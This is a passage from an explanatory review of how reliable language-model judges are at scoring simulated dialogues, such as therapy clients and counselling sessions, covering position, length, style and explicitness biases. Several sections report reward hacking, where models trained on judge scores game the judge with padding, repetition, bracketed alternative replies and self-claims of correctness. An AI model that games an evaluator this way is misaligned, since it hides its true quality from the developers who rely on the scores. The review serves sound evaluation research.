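The judges also gave much higher scores than the experts for softening sustain talk, which is a client's arguments against change. Here it is less clear that the judges were wrong, because a counsellor can only soften such arguments if the client makes some, and these clients seldom did. The experts found the clients compliant, formal and repetitive, and rated their naturalness 4.65 out of 10 on average.

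In one session, a client in his 60s says his new supervisor is too strict and that he can't bring himself to speak up. The counsellor suggests collecting specific examples and talking to colleagues. The client calls both good ideas, and they spend the remaining seven exchanges thanking and encouraging each other.

The right score for this counsellor's handling of resistance is unclear. The scale comes from a manual for human raters, Moyers, Manuel and Ernst's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (2015). Under its rules, a counsellor can score high without any sustain talk in the session, as long as the counsellor does nothing to provoke it. The judges' prompts left this rule out, but scores of 4 and above are consistent with it. The experts gave GPT-4-turbo with the one-line instruction an average of 2.87, close to the manual's starting score of 3. Raters using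 the manual must also know the specific change the counsellor is working towards, which the judges' prompts didn't include.

Whoever is right about the score, a 4 for these sessions is no evidence that the counsellor can handle a reluctant client. The same is true of any criterion that depends on the simulated person doing something first. A customer-service bot can't show how it handles complaints if the simulated customers never complain, and even an accurate judge can't make up for that. Kiuchi and colleagues recommend simulating clients who hesitate and disagree in plausible ways. Heo and colleagues attempt this with a simulator of people who resist advice. It would also help to report how many sessions gave the assistant a chance to show the skill, and to leave the others out of the average.

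### How reliable were the experts?

The experts' own ratings are a rough standard. The ICC for a single expert was only 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the scales and 0.03 for sustain talk, where the experts barely agreed on which sessions were better. Averaging makes the ratings more reliable, and Kiuchi and colleagues report ICCs for the averaged panel of 0.79 to 0.84 on the four scales and 0.30 for sustain talk. But those figures are for 15 raters per session, and the sessions had eight to ten. With nine raters, the formula for the reliability of an average gives about 0.69 to 0.76 on the four scales and 0.22 for sustain talk.

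This kind of disagreement makes it hard to say which of two similar sessions is better, but it can't easily explain why all four judges scored every counsellor's overall quality higher than the experts did. The experts' strictness could explain that, since they had no joint training in using the scales and other experts might have been more generous. But strictness alone wouldn't explain why the experts preferred a different prompt from the one GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 preferred.

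A flaw in the blinding might have strengthened that preference. The experts saw each counsellor under the same name throughout: Moon, Star or Sun. Five experts rated all 18 sessions. An expert who had found Star weak with one client may have expected Star to be weak with the next, which would widen the gaps between the counsellors' scores. Some of the experts were also co-authors of the study.

The study is small, with one session for each pairing of counsellor and client, so it can't show how much the scores would change if the same pair talked again. The transcripts are from April 2024, and the models that wrote them are long outdated. Newer models may make different mistakes as counsellors, which judges may find easier or harder to detect.

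Other studies help separate a judge's errors from disagreement among people. In Tiwari's test of short answers, the nine human raters agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs, so human disagreement can't be why the judges' scores tracked the human average so poorly. But both the judges and the model they scored were small, so the size of the error is weak evidence about current judges.

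*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) is harder to interpret. Its three model judges agreed with one another much more than its three human annotators did (for comprehensiveness, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the annotators), but the judges' scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the annotators' average. The paper concludes that the judges share a scoring pattern of their own rather than reproducing human judgment. However, with an alpha of 0.09, the average of three annotators has a reliability of only about 0.23, so even a perfect judge would correlate with it at about 0.48. Some of the weak correlation is therefore due to the unreliability of the human scores.

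### Changing the words but not the meaning

Scoring an identical text again is an easy test. A judge should also keep its verdict when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues tested this in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), using 300 requests about topics such as hiring, credit scores and visas. GPT-4o-mini answered each request and then rewrote its answer in ten ways, for example more formally, more briefly or with the verdict at the end. Six judges decided, among other things, whether each version was safe.

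| Judge | Same safety verdict across versions | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.9% | 0.13 |
| Command A | 98.4% | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.5% | 0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.8% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% | 0.34 |

GPT-4o-mini has the highest raw agreement but nearly the lowest alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. Together, these figures imply that it called fewer than 1% of the answers unsafe, and that when it called one version of an answer unsafe, it would call another version of the same answer unsafe only about 14% of the time. Haiku called roughly two thirds of the answers unsafe and would repeat that verdict on another version about 89% of the time. Haiku's consistency is more useful for finding unsafe answers, despite its lower raw agreement. The study had no human labels, however, so it can't show whether Haiku's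 verdicts were right.

These figures probably overstate the instability, because some of the rewrites changed more than the wording. The instructions asked for one version with a stronger endorsement and one with a more cautious one. An answer that recommends a job candidate with more confidence than the facts support may be less safe, so a judge could be right to change its verdict. The judges were more consistent (alphas from 0.63 to 0.82) on whether the answer was a refusal, which is easier to see in the text.

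Even a change in layout can affect a judge's score. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tests judges separately on repeated runs, paraphrases, length and layout. The four judges tested mostly held up on yes-or-no questions about harmful content but did worse at scoring school essays from 1 to 6. On the essays and on one of the two sets of harmful content, they did worst on layout changes such as extra spaces, blank lines and indentation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest result on paraphrased essays, giving the expected score to four out of ten. The test counts any other score as a failure, so a judge also fails if it disagreed with the essay's original score and gave the same score again after the paraphrase.

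A judge that gave every text a 4 would pass all these stability tests. To rule that out, a tester needs texts whose scores should change. Dev and colleagues edited 16 records of AI agents at work so that each broke the rules of the task, sometimes subtly. Three of the judges caught 14 of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. DeShong and colleagues got a similar test by accident when one of their dental-coaching models produced 35 answers that ran until they hit the length limit. Nearly all of these trailed off into repeated, unrelated or made-up text. Four of the five judges gave these answers much lower relevance scores. The fifth, Granite-4.2-30B, gave them an average of 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.99 for the coaching model's normal answers.

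## When does a judge reward explicit or trivial content?

Many rubrics have the judge score how well a conversation shows a particular quality, such as ambivalence or resistance. A sentence that states the quality outright is the easiest evidence to find. Real speakers often only imply these qualities, so a simulated patient who explains every feeling can outscore a more realistic one. Polite or repetitive remarks can also earn credit if they meet a criterion, even when they add nothing to the conversation.

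### Two patients who haven't quit smoking

Suppose a counsellor asks two simulated patients how they feel about giving up smoking. The first answers, "I'm really torn. Part of me wants to quit for my kids, but another part is scared of losing the one thing that calms me down." The second answers, "I got the patches. They're in the kitchen drawer. It's been a mad couple of weeks, so." Both patients are ambivalent, but only the first says so.

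*PATIENTACT* (Sabour, NG and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-point rubric for simulated therapy clients. The rubric is meant for whole sessions but also works for comparing these two replies. On its emotional authenticity scale, the top score goes to a client who shows ambivalence and complex emotions, and the bottom score to one whose emotional tone never changes.

A judge can score the first reply just by matching words. "Torn" means ambivalent, and the patient gives a reason for each side, so a 5 is easy to justify. The second reply takes some inference. Buying the patches suggests the patient wants to quit, leaving them in a drawer suggests she is reluctant, and the busy fortnight sounds like an excuse. But a patient who intends to start on Monday might say the same. A cautious judge might give this reply a 3, and a judge that notices only the flat tone might give it a 2.

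The rubric also has a scale for behavioural realism, which lowers the score for polished or textbook-like language. The second reply should score better on this scale. Which patient ranks higher therefore depends on which scale the developer looks at, or on how much weight each scale gets in an average.

A judge can prefer the first reply without reasoning badly. Imagine 1,000 real patients who are ambivalent and 1,000 who have made up their minds. Say that 20 of the ambivalent patients announce their ambivalence and 200 show it obliquely, while 1 of the decided patients sounds like the first reply and 80 sound like the second. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

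| | Ambivalent patients who answer like this | Decided patients who answer like this | Chance that the speaker is ambivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces it | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Shows it obliquely | 200 | 80 | 71% |

A patient who announces ambivalence gives stronger evidence of it than one who answers obliquely, but ambivalent patients answer obliquely ten times as often as they announce it. A judge that weighs the evidence correctly will be more confident that the first patient is ambivalent, even though the second is more typical. The judge's confidence that a quality is present therefore doesn't measure how realistically the patient shows it.

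Language models seem to be tentative about behaviour with several possible explanations. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, gave eight models 604 short stories about ambiguous social encounters. At first the models mostly offered neutral explanations, which they presented as possibilities. When a scripted user kept asking about the same event, the models became more certain without learning anything new. This is only indirect evidence about judges, because the models were explaining events to a user rather than judging dialogues. Still, it suggests that pressing a judge for a firmer reading of an oblique reply could make it more confident without giving it better grounds.

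Human speech can also contain less stated emotion than generated speech. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares generated patients with people who play patients for medical training. The human players' replies were emotionally neutral 69.3% of the time, and the generated patients expressed more fear, disgust and sadness. A rubric that gives credit for visible emotion would favour the generated patients for a trait that makes them less like the human players.

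### Agreement, repetition and good manners

Suppose a rubric has three yes-or-no criteria: the patient responds to the counsellor, stays consistent with the persona and engages with the treatment. The counsellor recommends nicotine patches, and the patient says, "Thank you, that makes sense. As I mentioned, I smoke about twenty a day and I've tried to quit twice. I'll definitely think about the patches."

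A simulated patient who thanks the counsellor, repeats facts from the persona and promises to think it over meets all three criteria, because the thanks count as a response, the facts match the persona and the promise counts as engagement. But the counsellor learns nothing from this reply. A patient who says "My brother did patches. Came out in a rash" reveals a worry the counsellor can address, yet a judge could easily give that patient a lower score for engagement.

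Criteria of this kind reward the presence of something, so a speaker can only gain by adding more. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on rubric scores by reinforcement learning, which gradually changes a model so that its answers score higher. Criteria that reward presence, such as stating a particular fact about blood plasma in pregnancy, made up 90.2% of the rubric's weight. Training raised the share of these criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%. A judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were longer, less concise and less accurate. The model was answering questions rather than taking part in dialogue, but a rubric for a simulated patient can have the same imbalance.

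The counselling sessions that Kiuchi and colleagues studied show a similar pattern. The judges had to explain their scores, and they often praised a respectful tone, an orderly structure and quick progress towards a plan, even when the counsellor showed little emotional depth. The experts complained about shallow reflection of feelings, too much direction and missed chances to explore the client's own reasons for change. Claude Opus 4.8 raised similar concerns more consistently than the other judges. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the tone, because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its score.

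In the same sessions, the structured prompt required two reflections that each added a new layer of meaning, but GPT-4-turbo often just paraphrased what the client had said. A judge that only counted reflections would have accepted these paraphrases.

### Training a model to please a judge

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct directly on a judge's scores for simulated human replies. The model saw the start of a conversation from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations that people wrote, and had to produce the next turn. The conversations average seven or eight turns.

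The judge compared each generated reply with the human reply in the dataset and gave it two scores from 0 to 1, one for similarity of meaning and one for completeness, or whether it contained all the relevant information in the human reply. The reward was the sum of the two scores, so the maximum was 2. One version of the model reasoned before it replied, and the other replied directly.

Judge scores rose throughout training, to about 1.8 with reasoning and 1.4 without. To find out whether the replies had become more human, Gandhi and colleagues measured the log-probability that each model gave to human replies it hadn't seen in training, where a number closer to zero means a better prediction. Two people also compared 100 replies from each model with the human replies, without knowing which was which, and picked the more appropriate one or declared a tie. A model whose replies were as good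 as the human ones would win about 50% of the time.

| Training | Mean log-probability of human replies | Wins against human replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.50% |
| Judge's reward, without reasoning | −4.4 | none |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | none |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on human replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Latent reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge-trained models got worse on both measures, and the one with the higher judge score made worse predictions. The log-probabilities appear to be averages per token (a word or part of a word). If so, the typical probability of each token in a human reply fell from 2.8% before training to 1.2% for the model without reasoning and 0.004% for the model with reasoning.

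The best results came from a method without a judge. The model writes a private thought *z* about the conversation *x*, and training rewards thoughts that make the human reply *y* more probable. It relies on this inequality:

log p(y | x) ≥ average over thoughts of log p(y | x, z)

Raising the right-hand side therefore raises a lower bound on the probability of the human reply. Chance could not explain the judge-trained models' complete failure. It could explain the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning in the human comparisons, because the difference between 49.75% and 47.25% is only about five of 200 judgments.

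The models had learned several ways to raise the judge's scores. They wrote very long replies, reaffirmed details from the conversation, asked needless questions, repeated recent turns word for word, and put alternative replies in brackets. Most of these tricks make sense given the completeness criterion, because a reply that mentions everything is likely to include whatever the human speaker mentioned, and the criterion doesn't penalize the extra content. When the researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, the models learned others.

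Log-probability alone would have been weaker evidence, because reinforcement learning tends to make a model concentrate on a few replies, which lowers the probability of all others, including good ones. A model that has already reasoned to one reply will also assign a low probability to a different one. But neither effect explains why people never preferred the judge-trained models' replies.

The judge was a weak model, the same 3-billion-parameter one that the researchers were training. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use for training, so these results don't show that a strong judge would have failed as badly. But even Claude Opus 4.5's scores matched people's only weakly on some of the qualities that make a reply sound human. On 50 replies, the correlation was 0.34 for intention and 0.35 for style, compared with more than 0.5 for similarity and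 completeness. With so few replies, the true value behind a correlation of 0.35 could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6.

Because of those correlations, the researchers left intention and style out of the reward. This was reasonable, but it meant the model learned only from the content of the replies. The correlations above 0.5 also came from ordinary replies, before any model had learned to exploit the judge. A judge that does well on ordinary text may do much worse once a model has adapted its text to that judge.

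Most evaluations don't train the simulator on the judge's scores. But a developer who tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the highest score also selects for whatever the judge happens to reward, though much more weakly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

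The bias distorts a comparison of two simulators when one states more outright, or repeats more, than the other. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the share of criteria that one judge marks as met but a stronger judge rejects, which could serve as a check. If that share were 5% for one simulator and 20% for the other, a higher score for the second would be suspect. But the stronger judge can have the same bias, and the check would then miss it.

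### Obvious faults and gradual harm

If judges depend on evidence they can easily point to, they should also catch obvious faults more often than subtle ones. In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on a client's unhelpful thoughts and habits. Their tests covered LLM judges and other reward models, which score replies to train another model.

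The test uses 118 counselling cases of six sessions each. At each point, the judge sees a summary of the therapy so far, the latest turns and two possible counsellor replies. One reply comes from the original case, and the other was written by a language model told to include a subtle form of one of 21 bad experiences that therapy clients report.

Six of the better models averaged 85.8% accuracy on misbehaviour by the therapist, such as judging or not listening to the client, and 79.4% on negative effects of treatment, such as losing hope. This fits the idea that gradual harm is harder to spot, but the gap is only about six points. Part of it may also come from the test, because a single reply can show that a therapist isn't listening but can hardly show that a client's problems grew worse after therapy.

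In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini had to prefer the original reply to four bad ones instead of one, and its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 62.7%. Zhou and colleagues take such drops as a sign that comparisons of two replies overestimate a judge's ability. However, some drop is unavoidable because the judge has four chances to go wrong. If its errors were independent, a judge with 83.7% accuracy on each pair would get all four right only 49% of the time.

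Judges have similar difficulty with replies that are fluent but out of character. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, asked judges how well replies matched a personality, such as a highly agreeable one. GPT-5.4 got 97% of cases right when the alternative was the opposite personality, but it put the right answer first in at most 46.6% of groups when the alternatives were near misses involving other traits.

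The second figure understates GPT-5.4's performance because the model scored answers on a five-point scale and a tie for first place counted as a failure. Comparing the answers in pairs, with half credit for ties, gives 79.1%. Li and colleagues got better results from smaller models by asking separately what the reply tries to do, what attitude it takes towards the other person and how it is worded. For Qwen2.5, this raised the pairwise figure on near misses from 71.7% to 80.9%. These questions focus the judge on the speaker's behaviour, so a reply can score well without naming the trait.

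### Warning the judge about articulate patients

A developer can also tell the judge to distrust explicit content. Sabour and colleagues' judge prompt lists warning signs of an artificial client, such as being unrealistically articulate about one's own psychological patterns, repeating the therapist's language, accepting every new interpretation with only token hesitation, and moving neatly from problem to insight to plan.

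Sabour and colleagues compared their simulator, PatientAct, with three others. PatientAct tracks how far the client trusts the therapist and withholds painful memories until trust is high enough. Before each reply, it also chooses an emotional reaction and a behaviour, which may be a form of resistance such as changing the subject. GPT-5.4 judged 160 sessions, and people with a background in psychology rated 80 of them, three people to a session. The researchers also tested PatientAct without the step that chooses a reaction and behaviour.

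| Simulator | Pace of disclosure: judge | Pace of disclosure: people | Resistance: judge | Resistance: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-ψ | 4.60 | 3.65 | 2.98 | 3.02 |
| AnnaAgent | 4.05 | 3.50 | 2.92 | 3.08 |
| ConsistentMI | 3.33 | 3.05 | 3.83 | 3.15 |
| PatientAct | 4.42 | 4.15 | 3.25 | 3.82 |
| PatientAct without the reaction step | 4.75 | 3.75 | 3.45 | 2.98 |

People thought PatientAct's clients disclosed things at the most natural pace and resisted most convincingly. Despite the warnings, the judge preferred Patient-ψ for disclosure and ConsistentMI for resistance. In one example, the Patient-ψ client has by the fourth turn talked about "walking on eggshells" around her partner and her fear of upsetting him. At the same point, the PatientAct client asks to talk about something else.

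Sabour and colleagues suggest that ConsistentMI's resistance is more structured and therefore easier for a language model to recognise. That would be the explicitness effect, but they didn't test it. The comparison with the reduced version of PatientAct is more informative, because the two versions share the same client profiles and the same rules about trust. On all five of the study's scales, the judge preferred the reduced version and people preferred the full one. A developer who relied on the judge would have removed the step that made the clients more convincing to people.

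The warnings may still have helped. The judge agreed with people that PatientAct was better than the other three simulators on behavioural realism. But the study has no results from a judge without the warnings, so it can't show what difference they made.

### Asking which reply is real

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger judge and a better question than Gandhi and colleagues did. The judge, Qwen3.5-397B, was given a person's earlier messages and two candidates for their next one, one real and one generated. It rated which candidate was real on a scale from 1 (surely the real one) to 7 (surely the generated one). The simulator, based on Qwen3-8B, received a higher reward for a higher rating.

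This question removes much of the advantage of explicit content. If the person usually writes six careless words, a full explanation of their feelings will look out of place next to the real message. The prompt also includes instructions not to reward generic fluency and to treat length as part of a person's style.

The judge was still open to exploitation. In early runs, the simulator learned to write messages that the judge found more human than the real ones. Wang and colleagues therefore capped the score *s* at 5:

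reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

The simulator gained nothing extra by scoring above 5 for human-likeness. Training also penalised messages that were much longer or shorter than the real ones.

The researchers then asked 360 people to pick the real message. They compared the new method with ordinary fine-tuning and with a reward for similarity to the real message. That reward resembles the one Gandhi and colleagues used but penalises unsupported content. The table shows how often people mistook the generated message for the real one. Each figure is based on 600 judgments.

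| Training | Chats with AI assistants | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49% | 41% |
| Similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Reward for passing as the real person | 57% | 50% |

The new reward did better than the similarity reward in chats but not on Reddit. The similarity reward also did far better here than in the earlier study, where the judge-trained models never won, so the new question can't be the main reason training no longer collapsed. Both methods started from a model already trained on real messages, and the similarity reward penalised additions. The study doesn't show which of these differences mattered most.

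The 57% is also slightly too high, since people would choose a perfect imitation half the time. By the reasoning behind the cap, the simulator may have learned to write the way people expect humans to write. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator could exploit the judge's blind spots, and they find the human results only partly reassuring.

Their other measurements show how much the question matters. A different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated GPT-5's Reddit messages as notably similar in content to the real ones, but did not rate them as convincingly human. Wang and colleagues think GPT-5's long messages happened to cover more of the real messages' main points. In the chats, the same judge rated how well each message fitted the conversation and the person's known habits. It gave messages from the trained simulator and the untrained Qwen3.5-397B higher scores than the person's own.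 Real people change the subject and leave connections unstated, so a judge that looks for a clear link to the conversation can mark them down.

The method also works only when each generated message has a real counterpart written at the same point in the same conversation. After a simulated patient has talked to a chatbot for 20 turns, its messages have no such counterpart. Judging one message at a time also can't reveal a patient who sounds natural in every reply but agrees with everything throughout the session.

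### Stated or shown, with everything else equal

None of these studies isolates the effect of stating something outright in a simulated dialogue. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, the judge-trained models' replies became longer, more repetitive and more polite at the same time. The two versions of PatientAct differ both in how the client reacts and in how openly the client talks about that reaction. Explicitness plausibly explains several of these results, but this is an inference.

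Models that learn from rubric scores sometimes add claims that their answer is correct, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which long self-evaluations fooled the judge. The closest experiment, in *OPD Before RL* (2026), measured how much such claims can matter in written answers rather than dialogue. A judge first gave a set of answers an average of 0.83 out of 1. The average fell to 0.42 when the judge scored the same answers again with instructions to give no credit for bare claims and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met.

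The answers were identical both times, so their length and style can't explain the drop. But the new instructions changed two things at once, and a demand for quotations might lower the score of any answer. Rescoring answers without such claims would show how much of the drop came from general strictness.

This remedy also works less well for simulated patients. A judge can check whether the rest of the text supports an answer's claim to be correct, but when a patient says "I'm really torn," the judge can quote that statement itself as evidence of ambivalence. Chacón Sartori's rule that the judge must quote the transcript guards against invented evidence, but using it to score patients for ambivalence could strengthen the judge's preference for announced feelings.

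We also can't detect a bias toward explicit content by checking whether judges are more generous than people, because a judge can be strict overall and still give too much credit to the more explicit of two patients. In *CPM-MultiAgent* (2026), a study of simulated patients, all four LLM judges rated the dialogues lower than experts did on every criterion. For overall simulation quality, experts averaged 4.22 out of 5, while the judges' averages ranged from 2.85 to 3.41.

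A direct test would need pairs of simulated conversations with the same facts, feelings and length, in which the patient states a feeling in one version and only shows it in the other. Clinicians would first confirm that both versions convey the feeling. Judges and people would then score each version separately, for the feeling and for realism. The effect would be measured by how much more the judges favoured the explicit version than the people did. A third version, with a neutral remark of the same length in place of the stated feeling, would show whether the judges were responding to the statement or to the extra words.

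## Which biases do language-model judges show in general?

A biased judge reacts in a consistent way to something that shouldn't affect its verdict, such as which of two conversations comes first. To find a bias, researchers change one feature of a text, keep the rest as close to the original as they can, and see how the verdicts change.

Two studies tested several biases this way, though on answers to questions rather than on dialogues. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) tested five judges on 375 specially built pairs of answers. In most pairs, the two answers have the same content, so an unbiased judge would declare a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer with the feature being tested minus the share for the other answer. A score of 0 means no overall preference. If there were no ties, a score of +0.76 would mean the judge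 picked the answer with the feature 88% of the time.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. They added a cue, such as padding or an emotional tone, to one answer and counted how many verdicts changed. They also sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed without a cue.

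### Which conversation comes first

Position bias is a preference for the text shown first or the text shown second. To test for it, researchers show the judge each pair in both orders. If the judge prefers conversation A in one order and conversation B in the other, its verdict depends on the order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls this a position flip and tries to predict it from the model's internal activity, which would remove the need to ask twice.

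Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's share of first-place picks was from one half. If there are no ties, this share depends on two kinds of pair:

share of first-place picks = ½ + (F − S) / 2

F is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the text shown first in both orders, and S is the share in which it picks the text shown second both times. On MT-Bench, the distance from one half ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. By this formula, Qwen must have picked the same position in both orders for at least 38% of pairs.

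A judge can score zero on this measure and still be unreliable. Suppose it sees each pair in both orders and picks whichever text comes first in 20% of pairs and whichever comes second in another 20%. The two biases cancel out in the score, but order decided the verdict in 40% of pairs. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted how often a judge changed its choice when the order was swapped. The median judge did so on 9% of pairs in MT-Bench and 17% in JudgeBench, which has harder questions.

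When a judge changes its verdict after the order of the options is swapped, the cause is sometimes just noise. Qwen3.8-27B changed 15% of its verdicts when Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order, but it also changed 9% when they repeated the same prompt, so the order itself accounts for only about 6 percentage points. This order effect was no more than 6 points for any of the five 2026 judges they tested, compared with 21 for GPT-4o and 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

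These low figures don't hold for every task. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a swap test on SummEval, a collection of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 pairs. In 794 of them it picked whichever summary came second, and in only one did it pick whichever came first. Norman and colleagues had found the same model close to neutral on MT-Bench, at 0.041. GPT-4o-mini also mostly favoured the second summary on SummEval, but in Yagubyan's test its majority verdict favoured the first answer for 21 of 29 questions. A developer therefore can't look up a judge's position bias and subtract it, but has to run the swap test on their own kind of dialogue, with the prompt that the judge will use.

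Position bias may also return with cheaper judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. The typical 2026 LLM judge costs 37 times as much as these models. All eight showed position bias, and changing the order changed between 8% and 24% of verdicts.

### Two half-hour conversations in one prompt

Züfle and colleagues found a much stronger position bias on CANDOR, the collection of long conversations between strangers. When Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B chose the more successful of two conversations, they picked the first about 90% of the time. By the formula above, at least 80% of their verdicts must have depended on the order.

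If position alone decides a judge's verdict on about 80% of pairs, the judge can be at most about 60% accurate when each pair is shown in both orders, because those verdicts are right exactly half the time. When choosing between transcripts of one very successful and one very unsuccessful conversation, Phi-4 was right 50.0% of the time and Qwen2.5 55.0%. Qwen2.5 could tell the same conversations apart when it scored them one at a time, and its scores put the successful one ahead in 94.3% of pairs.

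Long transcripts may make position bias worse, partly because the judge has to compare passages that are far apart. A judge can compare two short answers almost line by line. But CANDOR conversations last 34 minutes on average, which is about 5,000 words at an ordinary speaking rate, so matching parts of two conversations are thousands of words apart.

Long conversations can also be harder to tell apart overall, because each has good and bad stretches, and order matters most when the judge's confidence is low. Lukassen and colleagues could measure this because typed decision models give a probability with each verdict. Across most of their tests, cues changed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

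Length can't be the whole explanation, though. Qwen3.5-27B, a larger judge, read the same pairs of transcripts and was right 91.0% of the time. For the audio test, the researchers cut the recordings into shorter windows for the judges to compare, and Phi-4 still scored 50.0%. To isolate the effect of length, they would need to give the same judge both short and long excerpts from the same conversations.

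### Longer answers

Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer texts regardless of what the extra length adds. It is harder to test than position bias because longer answers are often better, so Soumik used two kinds of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, a model had expanded a short answer to an average of 2.8 times its length without adding facts. In the other 25, Soumik had cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete.

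| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Three of the five judges preferred the expanded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short ones. All five chose the complete answer over the cut one in at least 88% of cases, so Claude wasn't simply picking the shorter text.

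Norman and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, but Soumik's test is better evidence about length itself because it holds the content fixed. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict and got less than 0.011 for all 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini models in the table. They used ordinary answers, whose length and quality vary together in different ways. A judge that rewards length in some pairs and punishes it in others would also have a correlation near zero.

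Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025. Newer versions have since replaced the Gemini, Claude and GPT models, and Llama 3.3 70B dates from 2024. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, tend to mark down padded answers. Padding the better answer lowered the median judge's accuracy from 97% to 85%, while padding the worse answer barely changed accuracy.

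Many older tests would miss this new bias against padding because they pad only the worse answer, so a judge that dislikes padding reaches the right verdict partly for the wrong reason. Invented citations show the same pattern more strongly. Adding them to the worse answer raised the median 2026 judge's accuracy from 67% to 89%, while adding them to the better answer lowered it to 31%. A useful test therefore has to add the feature being tested to each answer in turn.

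Any fixed preference about length can mislead a judge of dialogue, because longer conversations tended to be better on CANDOR but worse among the booking calls.

### Formatting and tone

Style bias is a preference for how a text looks or sounds over its content. Soumik tested one form of it by showing judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. Each pair appeared in both orders, so position can't explain the result. This was the largest bias for four of the five judges, with scores from +0.10 to +0.76. Position bias was at most 0.04.

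Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it is not always a mistake. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. Four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. Two people and 30 pairs are too few to be sure that a judge that chose markdown 73% of the time differs from people, but a judge that chose it 97% of the time clearly does.

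The preference for markdown was strongest for technical answers. On maths questions, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the maximum of +1.00. For creative writing, Claude scored 0.00, while GPT-4o clearly preferred prose, at −0.45. A simulated patient's messages are closer to creative writing than to maths, so markdown may matter little in judging them. It is more likely to matter for a support assistant that answers with numbered steps. Lukassen and colleagues didn't test formatting, so their results can't show whether newer judges still prefer markdown.

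The study tested emotional tone, which is far more common in dialogue. It used GPT-4-Turbo to rewrite answers to maths and science questions so that they sounded cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer had such a tone, the median accuracy of the 2026 judges fell from 97% to 30%, the largest effect in the study. Cheerfulness did the least harm, and anger changed about 80% of verdicts.

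We can't apply these numbers directly to dialogue, because an angry customer is supposed to sound angry, while an angry explanation of long division is odd. The rewriting may also have made the explanation less clear, and clarity was the main difference between the better and worse answers. The result still gives developers a reason to check whether a judge marks down a whole conversation because the person in it is upset, as Heo and colleagues did with two psychology students.

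### Does debiasing work?

Soumik also compared a plain prompt with eight other ways of prompting a judge. These included asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, adding a five-part rubric, supplying a reference answer, showing the pair in both orders, and taking a vote among several runs or models. The method that worked best on MT-Bench combined reasoning and a rubric in one prompt, ran it with the pair in both orders, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed.

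The table shows how often each judge gave the correct label. On MT-Bench, the correct label is the human verdict, which can be a tie. On LLMBar, one answer is clearly better, but the other has features that make it look good.

| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: plain | LLMBar: combined | LLMBar: reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% | 83.5% |
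| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% | 83.0% |
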